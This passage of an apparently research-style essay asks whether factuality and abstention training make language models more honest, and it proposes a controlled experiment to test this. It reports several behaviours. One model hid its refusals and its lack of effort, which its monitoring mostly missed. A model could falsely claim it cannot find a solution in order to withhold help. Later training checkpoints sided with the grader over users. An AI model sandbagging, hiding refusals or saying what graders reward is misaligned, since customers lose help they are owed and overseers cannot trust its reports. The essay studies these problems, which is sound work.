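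GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model, showed almost no such gap, though its hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience was 92%, against Astra's 51%. Astra admitted ignorance more often than Sol but was also more likely to hide its lack of effort. The two models differ in many ways, so this doesn't mean that one change caused the other, but it is a clear case in which fewer hallucinations did not bring more honesty about the model's own work.

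The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks. Some tasks involved teaching models to evade monitoring, and OpenAI accepts that openly refusing many of these would arguably have been right. In those cases, the model's error was hiding its refusal. Abstention training doesn't obviously address this, because it teaches a model to say "I can't answer", and the honest statement here was "I won't do this".

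Abstention training could even make it harder to tell when a model is withholding help. "I don't know" is itself a claim about what the model knows, and it can be false. Error penalties give that response a score of zero whether or not the model had the answer. This hardly matters during training, since a right answer would have earned a point. In use, however, a model could avoid helping by falsely saying that it couldn't find a solution, and the customer would see the same cautious behaviour that the training was meant to produce.

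OpenAI found that the gap grew during reinforcement learning but did not establish exactly what caused it. Its monitoring mostly missed the behaviour. A customer would have little chance of noticing it either, because unfinished work on a difficult task looks like an ordinary failure.

### Siding with the grader

Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI have tested something close to the claim that training teaches models to predict their graders. For *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in the run more often did what the grader wanted.

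Factuality training may not make a model more honest in general. Developers use reinforcement learning to reward correct answers and well-judged abstentions. If more reinforcement learning makes a model care more about its grader, then a long course of factuality training could produce a model that tells the truth mainly because graders reward it. Such a model would pass every factual test where the grader is right, but it might say something false when it expected a reward for doing so.

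The study doesn't show that this happens in products. It followed one training run of a model that is now old, and the safety training developers add before release might reverse the trend. The conflict was also between what different people wanted, so a model might side with its grader on a matter of preference and still refuse to state a falsehood.

### An experiment that would test transfer directly

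All of this evidence is indirect, because the models being compared differ in much more than their factuality training. A better experiment would start with several copies of one model and change only that training:

| Copy | Training on the same factual questions |
| --- | --- |
| A | None |
| B | A reward for right answers only |
| C | A reward for right answers, a penalty for wrong ones, and credit for accurate confidence |
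| D | The same as C, but with some mistakes in the answer key that the model can recognise |

None of the training would mention lying, sales pressure or the model's own conduct. Afterwards, the researchers would test all four copies on MASK, on the test of honest code summaries, and on the matched tasks from OpenAI's study of Astra.

If C lied less than B, that would be good evidence of transfer, because both practised on the same questions and only C learned to admit uncertainty. If they lied equally often, admitting uncertainty would look like a separate skill from honesty. Copy D would show what happens when the reward conflicts with the truth. Suppose D gives the key's wrong answers in training, but still gives the right ones when the researchers ask neutrally and tell it that nobody is grading. It would then have learned to say what the grader rewards, and if it also lied more than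 C on MASK, that habit would have spread beyond the training questions.

The researchers would have to check that the training hadn't changed the models' beliefs. Copy D might come to believe the mistakes in the key and repeat them sincerely. The researchers would also need to report lies as a share of the examples where a model has a stable belief, so that a copy couldn't improve its score just by becoming vaguer. MASK doesn't count an evasive answer as a lie, and copy C's training would probably make it more evasive.

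To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the lying rate from 30% to 25%, at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 1,250 examples for each copy if they treated the samples as independent. MASK has 1,500 examples, of which 1,000 are public. Using the same examples for every copy would reduce the number required, but they would need to run each kind of training several times, because chance differences between runs could easily produce a gap of a few points.

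Outside researchers could do this with open models of the size used in the abstention studies. However, small models have fewer stable beliefs to contradict, and the worrying results come from much more capable models, GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5.1. OpenAI and Anthropic could do it with versions of their own models saved partway through training, and they already have most of the tests.
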